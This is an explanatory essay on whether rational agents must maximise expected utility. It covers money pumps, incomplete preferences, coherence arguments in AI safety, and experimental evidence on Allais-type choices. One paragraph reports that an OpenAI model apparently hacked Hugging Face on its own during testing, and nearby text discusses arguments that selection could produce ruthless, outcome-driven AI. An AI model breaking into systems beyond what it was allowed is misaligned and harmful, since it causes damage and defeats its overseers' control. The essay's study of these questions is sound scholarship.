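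In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object that such redescriptions are often trivial, incomplete and unconnected to the rest of decision theory. In Sen's examples of choices that depend on the menu, for instance, once the options are redescribed, no menu contains another, so a rule about what happens when a menu shrinks never applies. Baccelli and Mongin propose testing a redescription by developing it into a full theory. When they did this for Allais's choices, using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they could keep the axiom or reproduce the choices, but not both.

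The philosopher Schwarz prefers to keep the expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function. The alternative is to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule. He accepts that this may be more convenient for some purposes, but thinks it unfortunate that both projects are called "expected utility theory", since what violates one need not violate the other.

### Which differences count?

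We can't solve the problem by banning redescription, because some apparent cycles are reasonable. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. If we count staying at home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not, his ranking becomes

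home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice,

and the cycle disappears.

Broome wanted to allow this redescription without allowing Herb's. He proposed that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference. Keeping a promise presumably is too, and winning a treat by a fair coin toss might be. But Herb wants only a return from his shares, and he gets the same return whether he buys Fiat instead of Renault or Fiat instead of Volkswagen. These therefore count as one outcome, and his preferences are still circular.

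This remedy is a problem for followers of David Hume, who held that reason does not judge our ends. On a moderate version of this view, preferences can be irrational only in combination. Broome's principle implies that Herb ought to be indifferent between the two ways of buying Fiat, so preferring either one would be irrational in itself. Humeans can't accept that, but if they let Herb distinguish outcomes as he likes, they can no longer criticise any pattern of choices.

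Broome's principle is also hard to apply. Filipović imagines that if Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly after refusing to go mountaineering. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish two outcomes, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of certain comparisons is not. If it isn't, Maurice may wonder why he should follow a rule that excludes something he cares about.

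Dreier offers a Humean solution in *Rational preference*. He accepts Maurice's four outcomes but asks for preferences between more pairs of them. There are six pairs, and Maurice can face only three as real choices. For example, he can never choose between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is on offer. But he can imagine that choice. Since he ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, transitivity requires him to rank home without cowardice above mountaineering. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even after the redescription.

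So transitivity still rules something out without anyone having to judge Maurice's ends. Filipović replies that Herb could pass the same test. Herb might sincerely say that he prefers a Fiat chosen over a Renault both to a Volkswagen and to a Fiat chosen over a Volkswagen. Adding these imaginary preferences makes him consistent, but his real choices look no more sensible than before. Dreier's test is also awkward for economists who define preferences by choices, since nobody can observe a choice that can't arise.

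Another philosopher, Mamou, argued in 2020 that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the agent finds relevant, and that choosing this description belongs to a separate theory. Filipović objects that Herb does find the rejected share relevant. The agent's interests would then determine both which outcomes count as different and how they rank, so it would be no surprise if the two agreed. But if we use someone else's standards to decide which differences count, we need a theory of good reasons as well as rules of consistency. That theory will depend on context, since what counts as cowardly varies from place to place.

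Filipović also doubts that money pumps can justify transitivity for redescribed outcomes. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves the agent worse off. Maurice would pay a little to exchange mountaineering for Rome, and a little more to exchange Rome for staying at home. If he is then offered mountaineering, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he pays to go mountaineering again. He is back where he started with less money, even though his preferences over the four outcomes are transitive. Broome thought this unfair, because the last offer takes away Maurice's chance to stay at home without cowardice. Filipović answers that the trader hasn't deceived Maurice, and that the threat of losing money is no argument for transitive preferences if they don't prevent such losses.

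Filipović concludes that we should describe outcomes coarsely, as home, Rome and mountaineering, and accept that rationality does not always require transitivity. Maurice could avoid switching endlessly between the options by taking the first one he finds acceptable. Filipović's conclusion is about how people ought to choose. An economist who wants to predict choices needs a description of outcomes that allows predictions to fail, and can leave open whether Herb's reasons are good.

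### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a recipe for a utility function that fits any behaviour, whether or not the agent has anything like a motive. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, where a history h lists everything the agent has observed and done so far. For any policy, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

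and add up these numbers over time.

A robot might have motors that make it twitch at every step and do nothing else. Its policy is to twitch after every history, so each twitch has utility 1 and any other action has utility 0. If the robot runs for ten steps whatever it does, twitching at every step gives a total of 10, and every alternative gives less. The robot therefore maximises utility, although it has no goal in any ordinary sense.

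The recipe needs a correction when actions affect how long the robot lasts. Suppose it breaks after three twitches unless it spends the first step oiling itself, in which case it can twitch for the other nine steps. Oiling first earns 0 + 9 = 9, while twitching from the start earns 3, so the robot that twitches from the start no longer maximises U. The correction is to set the utility of every later step to 0 once the robot departs from its policy. Oiling first then earns 0, and twitching until it breaks earns 3, the most possible. Shah's version works without the correction if the robot never stops, because no behaviour can earn more than 1 at each step.

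A robot that aimed to twitch as often as possible would oil itself, whereas a robot whose motors simply make it twitch would not. Both maximise some utility function, so we can't infer whether a robot will look after itself from the fact that it is a utility maximiser. Nor can we infer this from the corrected function unless we already know the policy, because the function only copies it. The numbers in Herb's table work the same way, with 1 for whatever he takes and 0 for whatever he leaves.

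### What would count against the model?

The recipe works because it lets utility depend on every detail of what the agent does. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* similarly points out that if we may attach any reward to any step, every policy is the best one for some set of rewards, because we can make the reward for following it large enough to outweigh everything that happens later. The theorem avoids this by letting utility depend only on the final state. On this view, we should ask whether an agent maximises utility over something specific, such as final states, rather than over anything at all.

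Economists can restrict the motives in the model by letting utility depend only on how much money each person gets. Some people contradict this model by refusing free information about how their choice affects a stranger, and so choosing less generously than they would if they knew. Economists can explain this behaviour by adding self-image to the utility function, but they must then give up the claim that only money matters.

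The description also has to match what people believe. Otherwise, Thoma points out, a change of belief will look like inconsistency. The diner who has read about mad cow disease now sees the steak as a risk, so switching to fish does not refute a model in which utility depends on taste and health. But if the diner strictly prefers steak one evening and fish another, with the same beliefs, health and appetite, that model is wrong.

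A single choice rarely refutes a model, even if we fix what utility depends on. Suppose the twitching robot's utility may depend only on whether it is working or broken at the end. It twitches and breaks when oiling would have kept it working, so being broken must be at least as good as working. Now move it to a room where twitching winds a spring that keeps it working, and oiling would jam it. It twitches again, so working must be at least as good as being broken. Only a function that makes the two equally good fits both observations, and that function would fit anything the robot did. If we specify what an agent would do in many situations, we can rule out goals that are consistent with its behaviour in just one.

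Experiments with people use the same method. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects made 75 decisions about lotteries over five rounds. The analysis treated a lottery as the same option wherever it appeared, so a subject's choices could fail to fit a single ranking. If it had counted each lottery as a new outcome in every decision, everyone would have passed. Only 26% of subjects made choices that fitted a single ranking perfectly, and 65% of these (about 17% of all subjects) also satisfied expected-utility theory throughout. The test is strict, since one careless choice can be enough to fail it.

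We can also estimate utilities from some choices and use them to predict others. Suppose Hodgson's option A gives the chooser $4 and a stranger $4, while option B gives the chooser $5 and the stranger nothing. Someone who takes A might enjoy losing money or might care about the stranger. We can find out by offering the same person a choice between $4 and $5 that affects nobody else. A person who enjoys losing money will take the $4, and a person who cares about the stranger will take the $5.

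If the chooser cares about the stranger, we can test how. Suppose their utility is a weighted sum, with weight w on the stranger's money and 1 − w on their own. Option A, which gives each person $4, is then worth 4(1 − w) + 4w = 4. Option B, which gives the chooser $5 and the stranger nothing, is worth 5(1 − w), so a chooser who takes A must have a w of at least 0.2. Suppose the same chooser then decides between $6 for themselves with $8 for the stranger, and $8 for themselves with nothing for the stranger. The first option is worth 6 + 2w and the second 8 − 8w, so the chooser should prefer the first if w is above 0.2 and be indifferent if w is exactly 0.2. If they strictly prefer the second, their utility is not this weighted sum.

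That chooser might still dislike inequality. With Fehr and Schmidt's function and the earlier values α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, option A is worth 4 and option B is worth 3, so the chooser takes A. Taking $6 while the other person gets $8 is worth 6 − 0.8 × 2 = 4.4, so the chooser prefers to keep the $8, which is worth 8 − 0.4 × 8 = 4.8. But $6 each is worth 6, so the function predicts that the same person will accept that split instead of keeping the $8. If they refuse, these values of α and β are wrong.

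Hodgson is right that an economist can always try another utility function when one fails, and that predictions come from the added assumptions and not from utility maximisation alone. But those assumptions distinguish concern for a stranger from dislike of inequality or a taste for losing, and evidence can count against each of them.

Redescriptions can be tested in the same way if the new outcome appears in more than one choice. Suppose we keep a utility of −2 for getting nothing after turning down a certain 100 million francs. A gamble that pays 500 million with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is then worth

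1.2p − 2(1 − p) = 3.2p − 2,

which is more than 1 only if p is above about 94%. Without the regret, the gamble would be worth taking at any p above about 83%. Someone who takes it at 90% therefore counts against this account of regret, and someone who refuses it at 99% counts against both sets of utilities. Herb's labels allow no such test, because each of his six outcomes appears in only one choice.

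## Must a consistent agent be a utility maximiser?

People who obey the axioms of expected-utility theory maximise expected utility. A common argument for obeying them is that anyone who breaks an axiom can lose out by their own standards, for instance to a money pump, as Maurice did. If every violation led to such losses, an agent that wanted to avoid them would have to be a utility maximiser.

### The dean's three contracts

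In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a job candidate in 1955 who already holds contract A. The dean has two other contracts to offer.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in rank costs only $500 a year. But the candidate prefers C to A, since C pays $1,000 more and that outweighs the difference in rank. The dean offers C in exchange for A and $20, then B in exchange for C and $20, and then A in exchange for B and $20. The candidate accepts every offer and ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then repeat the same offers.

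The exact price doesn't matter, because anyone who prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay some amount, however small, to get the one they prefer.

This candidate treats each offer as if it were the last. Someone who knew all three offers in advance would see that taking B leads to buying back A, for a total of $60. They would rather have C for $20, so they would stop after the first exchange, having made an ordinary purchase of something they prefer to A.

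Gustafsson therefore changes the order so that the chance to pay comes first. The candidate again holds A and knows what is coming:

1. The dean offers to end the meeting for $20, and the candidate keeps A.
2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to exchange A for B at no charge and end the meeting.
3. If the candidate refuses again, the dean offers to exchange A for C at no charge.

The candidate works backwards. At the last offer they would take C, because they prefer it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave them with C, which they like less, so they would take B. Refusing to pay the $20 would then leave them with B, and they would rather have A and be $20 poorer. So they pay $20 for a contract they could have kept by refusing everything. With a longer series of offers, the loss can exceed $1 million.

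Gustafsson needs several assumptions to conclude that circular preferences are irrational. One is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. Another is that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, which the parent with one treat and two children had reason to reject. A third is that the candidate correctly predicts their own later choices. Because paying ends the meeting, the candidate needs to trust their own judgement only at points they could reach by choosing sensibly.

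The candidate might object that "A for $20 when I could have had it for free" is worse than "A for $20", and so refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies, using a principle much like Broome's, that it is irrational to care about this difference, so the two outcomes count as one.

He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an irrational choice in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Pointing out that deans rarely behave like this is therefore not an objection to the argument. But for the same reason, the argument gives no estimate of how much people with circular preferences actually lose.

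### Options that an agent cannot rank

Circular preferences look odd even without the dean, but it is less obvious what is wrong with incomplete preferences. Suppose Priya has a ticket for a concert and could instead have dinner with an old friend. She doesn't prefer either one to the other. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to one would make her choose it, but she finds them so different that a dollar doesn't decide it. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

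Let A be the concert, A− the concert with $1 less in her pocket, and B the dinner. Priya prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−. Someone offers her the dinner for her ticket, and she accepts. They then offer the ticket back for the dinner and $1, and she accepts again. She now has A− when she could have kept A.

However, her preferences don't require her to accept either offer. If she stops after the first, she has a dinner she likes no less than the concert, and the would-be exploiter has gained only a ticket. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone.

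He argues instead that Priya should refuse the first exchange. Accepting both offers is irrational, so if nothing is wrong with her preferences, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then the free concert is gone and she has no preference between the dinner and A−, so it must be the first. Whether the first choice is rational can't depend on what she does afterwards, so she should refuse the exchange even if she would have kept the dinner. In general, she should avoid a choice that can't lead to anything she prefers to what she could have now but might lead to something worse.

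This caution allows a more effective pump. Priya holds the ticket and knows she will get up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

1. Pay $1 and keep the ticket.
2. Pay $2 and keep the ticket.
3. Exchange the ticket for the dinner.
4. Exchange the ticket and $1 for the dinner.

At the last offer she might choose either option, because a dollar isn't enough to settle her choice between the concert and the dinner. So if she refuses the free dinner, she might end up paying $1 for it, and she can't get anything she prefers to a free dinner. If she is cautious, she therefore takes the free dinner. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between the concert at a cost of $2 and a free dinner, and again she might choose either. So if she refuses to pay $1 at the start, she might end up paying $2, and at best she gets a dinner that she doesn't prefer to the concert at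 $1. If she is cautious, she therefore pays the $1, for a ticket that she could have kept for free.

Gustafsson takes completeness for granted when he uses money pumps to defend the other three axioms. If the argument for completeness fails, so does his argument that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. For continuity, he also finds only something close to a money pump.

### Thornley's reply

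Writers on AI safety have often appealed to "coherence theorems". These supposedly show that any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Since advanced AI systems will presumably avoid such strategies, they conclude that these systems will be utility maximisers. In a 2023 forum post written with Dan Hendrycks, the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the cited theorems and argued that none of them establishes the claim about dominated strategies.

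Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, proved which preferences a utility function can represent. Their theorems are not about losses. "Dutch book" arguments are, but they apply to beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. This is a reason to have probabilities that add up to one, but it doesn't restrict what anyone wants. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

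Money-pump arguments come closer to what these writers need, but they rest on assumptions that an agent might not satisfy. Thornley shows how an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being money-pumped by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down.

Under this policy, Priya can still exchange her ticket for the dinner. When she is then offered A−, she remembers turning down A, which she prefers to A−, and keeps the dinner. In the series of four offers, she would not pay $1 for a dinner after refusing it for free, or pay $2 for the concert after refusing to pay $1. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to a free concert or a free dinner, so she no longer has any reason to pay out of caution.

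Thornley proves that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own choices. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because she prefers X to Y. Taking Z would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer X to Z, so she would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X and taken X.

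The policy violates Gustafsson's assumption that only what can still happen is relevant. He would call the free concert a sunk cost once she has given it up. The assumption may be right as an account of rationality, but it is a weak reason to predict that agents will have complete preferences, because an agent that keeps track of what it has turned down avoids the losses that were supposed to make it complete its preferences.

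### Does the policy make her a maximiser anyway?

Critics of Thornley's policy object that an agent following it comes to look like a utility maximiser. Once Priya has traded the concert for the dinner, she refuses the concert at $1, just as she would if she had ranked the dinner higher all along. In any single series of offers that she foresees, she ends up with something no worse than any alternative, and some utility function ranks that result highest.

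The objection is stronger when similar choices recur. Suppose Priya chooses a concert over a dinner one week, a dinner over a concert the next, and a dinner over a concert plus $1 in the third. She ends up with one concert and two dinners, but she could have had the same evenings and an extra dollar by choosing dinners in the first two weeks and the concert in the third. If the order doesn't matter to her, she has followed a dominated strategy. To avoid this, she must apply the policy to whole three-week programmes, which means taking the concert and the dollar in the third week. Her three choices then fit a utility function that ranks concerts and dinners equally.

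But we can still tell Priya apart from a maximiser by asking what she would do from different starting points. If she begins with the concert, she may refuse the dinner. If she begins with the dinner, she may refuse the concert with $1 added. For a maximiser, this would require

u(concert) ≥ u(dinner) ≥ u(concert + $1) > u(concert),

which is impossible. She loses nothing from either starting point, because only one of them is real. An observer who sees a single series of trades might attribute a utility function to her, but couldn't use it to predict what she would have done if she had started with something else.

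### A committee whose members hold vetoes

In 2019 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth suggested modelling such agents as committees. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee accepts an exchange only if at least one member gains and none loses. He was thinking partly of markets, which may have no utility function of their own even if every trader has one.

For Priya, one member might care mainly about music and the other mainly about friendship.

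| | Music member | Friendship member |
|---|---|---|
| Concert + $1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Concert | 4 | 1 |
| Concert − $1 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Dinner | 1 | 4 |

If Priya starts with the concert ticket, the music member vetoes trading it for the dinner. If she starts with the dinner, the friendship member vetoes trading it for the concert, even with $1 added. Both members would accept an extra dollar and neither would give one up for nothing, so no series of trades can leave Priya with what she started with and less money.

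In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already proved how much of expected-utility theory survives in a model like this. If an agent's preferences satisfy the other axioms but may be incomplete, there is a set of utility functions such that

L ≽ M if and only if EUᵢ(L) ≥ EUᵢ(M) for every function i in the set.

An agent with a set of utility functions still weighs outcomes by their probabilities and obeys transitivity and independence. If the set has only one function, this is ordinary expected-utility theory. If it has more than one, the agent has no fixed rate at which it trades music for friendship, and we can't predict what the agent will choose without knowing what it already has.

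The vetoes can be wasteful. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two exchanges somebody offers Priya. On heads, the exchange would raise the music member's utility by 3 and lower the friendship member's by 1. On tails, it would do the reverse. A committee with vetoes refuses both. But if the members agree before the toss to accept whichever exchange comes up, each can expect to gain

½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1.

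In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell used this kind of agreement to argue that incomplete preferences tend not to last. An agent that can commit itself to such an agreement has a reason to do so, and afterwards it behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In the example, equal weights would lead the agent to accept both exchanges, since each raises the sum by 2. Other weights would have the same result as long as neither member counts more than three times as much as the other, so the agreement narrows the agent's trade-offs without fixing them completely.

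This is a better argument for completeness than the four offers, because it doesn't depend on someone exploiting the agent, and the members gain by their own standards. It applies only if the agent foresees opportunities that favour different members and can keep to the agreement, even though the friendship member would prefer to use its veto once the coin has landed on heads.

### Pressure to become more consistent

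An agent can be under pressure to obey the axioms even if no theorem shows that it must. Grace (2021) makes this argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replying to Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function. The agent's internal preferences may still conflict, which can give it a reason to change.

Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 version with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. If the program wants the user to have money and a good membership, but weighs them differently in each comparison, it has wasted money by its own standards. Its choices could also be explained by supposing that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

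The program might notice this and correct itself, its makers might correct it, or users might switch to a competing program that wastes less. Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent close to where it started. Suppose an agent sometimes sells a red ball for 10 blue ones and sometimes buys one for 15, losing five blue balls whenever it does both. It will more likely settle on a price of about 12 than develop a desire to alternate between buying and selling in an intricate pattern. Because it then wastes less, it will also pursue its aims more effectively.

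It is unclear how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans consistent, and that an agent with nothing like preferences may face no such pressure. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a forum post, asks why animals, humans and large AI models do not already have fixed and consistent goals if consistency is so useful, and calls for evidence that systems become more consistent with more training.

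In the comments on the LessWrong version of Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximise utility internally. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. Health points are related to real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would still be a great advance to prove that health points guide good decisions about which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that health points might help with those decisions, as utilities help economists, but thought neither would help anyone understand how a liver or a mind works.

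Grace and Shah disagreed less than it had seemed. Both accepted that an agent with weak or conflicting goals has some reason to pursue them more consistently. Shah objected to the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all, which he thought no theorem could justify.

### Does training supply the missing step?

The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's original 2018 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known defenders of coherence arguments, wrote that Shah's objection missed the point. In principle, an agent might value paying to trade in circles. But developers usually train AI systems by scoring their results, and a system that wastes resources trading in circles scores lower. Evolution also selects against such waste in animals.

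Yudkowsky cited a recent break-in at the AI company Hugging Face as an example of a system steering effectively towards a result. CBS News reported that an OpenAI model had hacked the company on its own during testing (*CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI model "very weird and unprecedented"*, 2026).

A critic replied that this argument makes two claims. The first is that training on results makes a system care about outcomes, and the second is that a capable system that cares about outcomes will pursue them consistently. The critic found both reasonable, but said that only the second is a coherence argument and that most of the disagreement is about the first. No theorem about preferences can settle whether future systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes, because that depends on how developers choose to train them.

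To show how much depends on this, the critic imagined a class of teenagers trading on a pretend stock market. They don't care about ending up with money and trade only to make the prices match their favourite funny numbers, so anyone who did want the money could make easy profits. Another commenter answered that the teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who behave consistently. The critic thought this missed the question about AI, which is whether a given system cares about the money at all.

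The commenter's answer describes a real kind of selection, since consistent traders can take over a market without anyone changing their mind. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* similarly argues that if AI systems worked unsupervised for a very long time, the influence of their early training on human writing would gradually fade, until selection for results determined all their behaviour. But traders who run out of pretend money disappear only because they need money to keep trading. A system that wastes resources faces the same pressure only if its survival, or its next round of training, depends on those resources.

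Selection for results also works more directly against circular preferences than against incomplete ones. Priya can follow Thornley's policy in a single series of offers without losing money, so a process that penalises only waste creates no pressure to remove the gap in her preferences between concerts and dinners. But much of AI training gives each result a single score, which ranks every pair of results. A system trained to raise that score is under pressure to choose between concerts and dinners according to the score, at least in the kinds of situation that come up in training.

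## Do real agents have fixed final goals?

Forum writers sometimes call a person or an AI system a "terminal-goal seeker", meaning that it has a final goal and chooses whatever serves that goal best. The phrase combines three assumptions: that the agent's choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function, that its final goals stay the same over time, and that some process inside it represents those goals and selects actions to achieve them.

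An agent can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The robot whose motors make it twitch is perfectly consistent, but no part of it aims to twitch. A woman who devotes her twenties to painting and her thirties to farming may choose consistently within each decade, even though her final goals have changed. A man who plans carefully for his retirement may rank the same two investments differently depending on how a salesman describes them.

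### Allais's two choices

The best-known evidence against consistency is Allais's pair of choices. We can describe them as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, but D over C. To see which axiom this violates, let X be 100 million for certain, and let Y be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Then

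A = 0.11X + 0.89(100) and B = 0.11Y + 0.89(100),

C = 0.11X + 0.89(0) and D = 0.11Y + 0.89(0).

Independence requires a preference between X and Y to survive both mixtures. Someone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

Savage made Allais's choices himself when he first saw the problem. He then drew up a table like this one, decided that he had made a mistake, and changed his second choice. But when the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students arguments for both sides in 1974, few changed their minds.

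How often people make Allais's choices depends on the details of the problem. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments and called the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large but hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters state the overall probabilities instead of describing the gamble in stages. In some other designs, people tend to violate independence in the opposite direction.

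A related problem is the common-ratio effect. In 1979 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that 80% of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice just divides both probabilities of winning by four, so independence requires the same preference in both. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's questions with about 4,000 people in 19 countries and found nearly all the original patterns, though some were weaker. But in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) reanalysed 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that this effect, too, depends on how experimenters set up the choices.

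Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from careless mistakes. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the certain prize and obeys independence, but makes enough errors that she chooses it only 80% of the time. Dividing the probabilities of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which makes errors more likely. On a standard model of errors, she then takes the safer option only 59% of the time. She will switch from safe to risky with probability 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 0.33, and from risky to safe with probability 0.2 × 0.59 ≈ 0.12. An experimenter could mistake this imbalance for a violation of independence.

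In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked people to state how much each gamble was worth to them instead of choosing between gambles, and found no systematic common-ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that tests based on valuations are themselves biased. The two sides disagree about how far people depart from independence in a predictable direction, but neither denies that individual choices vary.

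### Inconsistency without risk

People may violate other axioms of expected-utility theory more seriously than independence. *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested all the theory's axioms on each subject separately. For most subjects, violations of independence were small compared with violations of more basic requirements, such as ranking options transitively or preferring a gamble that is plainly better.

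Choices among ordinary goods can also be inconsistent. In 1997 the economist Reinhard Sippel gave students a series of budgets to spend on eight goods, including magazines, soft drinks and sweets, which they consumed in the laboratory. In his two experiments, 5 of 12 and 19 of 30 students violated GARP, the consistency test that most of Andreoni and Miller's givers passed. Sippel's students had to weigh eight goods at changing prices, while the givers were dividing money between two people and had only two amounts to compare. The count of violators includes students whose choices only just contradicted each other, so it doesn't show that most students chose at random.

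A more systematic inconsistency appears when experimenters ask about the same options in two ways. In 1971 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1;
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 subjects, 73% did this every time they chose the safer bet. Suppose someone prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5. If the prices are accurate, then

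safer bet ≻ riskier bet ∼ $5 ≻ $3 ∼ safer bet,

which is a circle. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same preference reversals among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, suspecting that it would disappear with proper incentives, but it did not.

### Preferences that people construct

A common explanation for these reversals is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of looking up a ranking they already have. If so, there may be no fact about which bet a person preferred before being asked.

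Constructed preferences can still look orderly. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked them the most they would pay for each. Students with high digits offered up to three times as much as those with low ones. Nearly all of them still offered more for a keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Someone who saw only one student's offers might infer a sensible set of values and not notice that an arbitrary number had affected how high the offers were.

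Slovic's view fits unfamiliar bets and products better than things people have long cared about. A mother already wants her child to live before a researcher asks her about it. But if people construct many of their smaller preferences, consistent answers within one conversation are weak evidence that those preferences existed beforehand or will last.

### Means that become ends

Even goals that people hold for years can change. John Stuart Mill observed in 1861 that people first want money for what it can buy, and some come to want it for itself. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called this kind of change "functional autonomy". One of his examples was a former sailor who longs for the sea, although he may have first gone to sea only to earn a living.

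A behaviour can outlast its purpose as a habit, without becoming a final goal. In a 2011 experiment, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people at a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was stale, even though they disliked it. They ate less of the stale popcorn when they watched in a meeting room or had to eat with their non-dominant hand. We can tell a new final goal from a habit by whether the person looks for other means when the usual one fails. A habitual popcorn eater probably won't go searching for stale popcorn, but a miser who loses access to his bank will look for another way to keep his money.

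People can also adopt a final goal on purpose. Some writers in the effective altruism movement distinguish life goals from life plans. A doctor whose life plan is a medical career may work hard to save patients but think little about saving lives outside the hospital. If saving lives becomes her life goal, she looks for better ways to do it throughout her life, perhaps by changing jobs, and tries to keep herself from losing interest. She may have chosen the goal because it gave her status or a sense of meaning, but she now measures success by the lives saved.

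This account explains how a goal can become more stable than the needs that first made it attractive. It also implies that such goals are unusual, because many people pursue their plans only within a particular role. A life goal doesn't have to be a fixed result. Someone may aim to be a good parent, which depends on how they act from day to day, or to do whatever they would endorse after long reflection, without yet knowing what that is. The account rests largely on introspection, so it is better evidence that some people think about their lives this way than that their goals last.

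### Choosing who to become

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices change what people value in ways they can't foresee. Suppose Elena is deciding whether to have her first child. She now prefers a life without children, but if she had a child, she might prefer life with that child. She also can't know what being a parent would be like for her until she becomes one, so Paul doubts that she can assign a utility to it in advance.

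Elena could ask other parents and estimate how likely she is to be glad of her choice, much as Ann estimated whether Ben would prefer the sea. Paul objects that this would replace Elena's own view of her future with statistics about other people, and suggests that Elena could instead choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

If Elena accepts the statistics, expected-utility theory can handle her uncertainty about her later tastes, but it does not determine whether she should give weight to those tastes. A utility function represents one ranking, and Elena may have a different one later. She could use a broader function that values satisfying whatever tastes she ends up with, but then she would have a reason to acquire tastes that are easy to satisfy.

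### Could the deeper goals stay the same?

Some apparent changes of goal are only changes of belief, as when Ron learns which medicine works better. A man who leaves politics for charity work may have wanted to reduce poverty all along and lost faith in his party. We could test this by asking whether he would go back if the party became effective again. If he would, his final goal may never have changed.

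In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. In their account, people who listen to a lot of music seem to develop a taste for it because practice makes them better at turning an hour of music into appreciation, which they wanted from the start.

Suppose a man's utility is the number of units of enjoyment he gets from an evening. At first, cards give him 3 units and music gives him 2, so he plays cards. If practice raises his enjoyment of music to 5 units, he listens to music instead. His choice changes even though his utility function still measures enjoyment in the same way.

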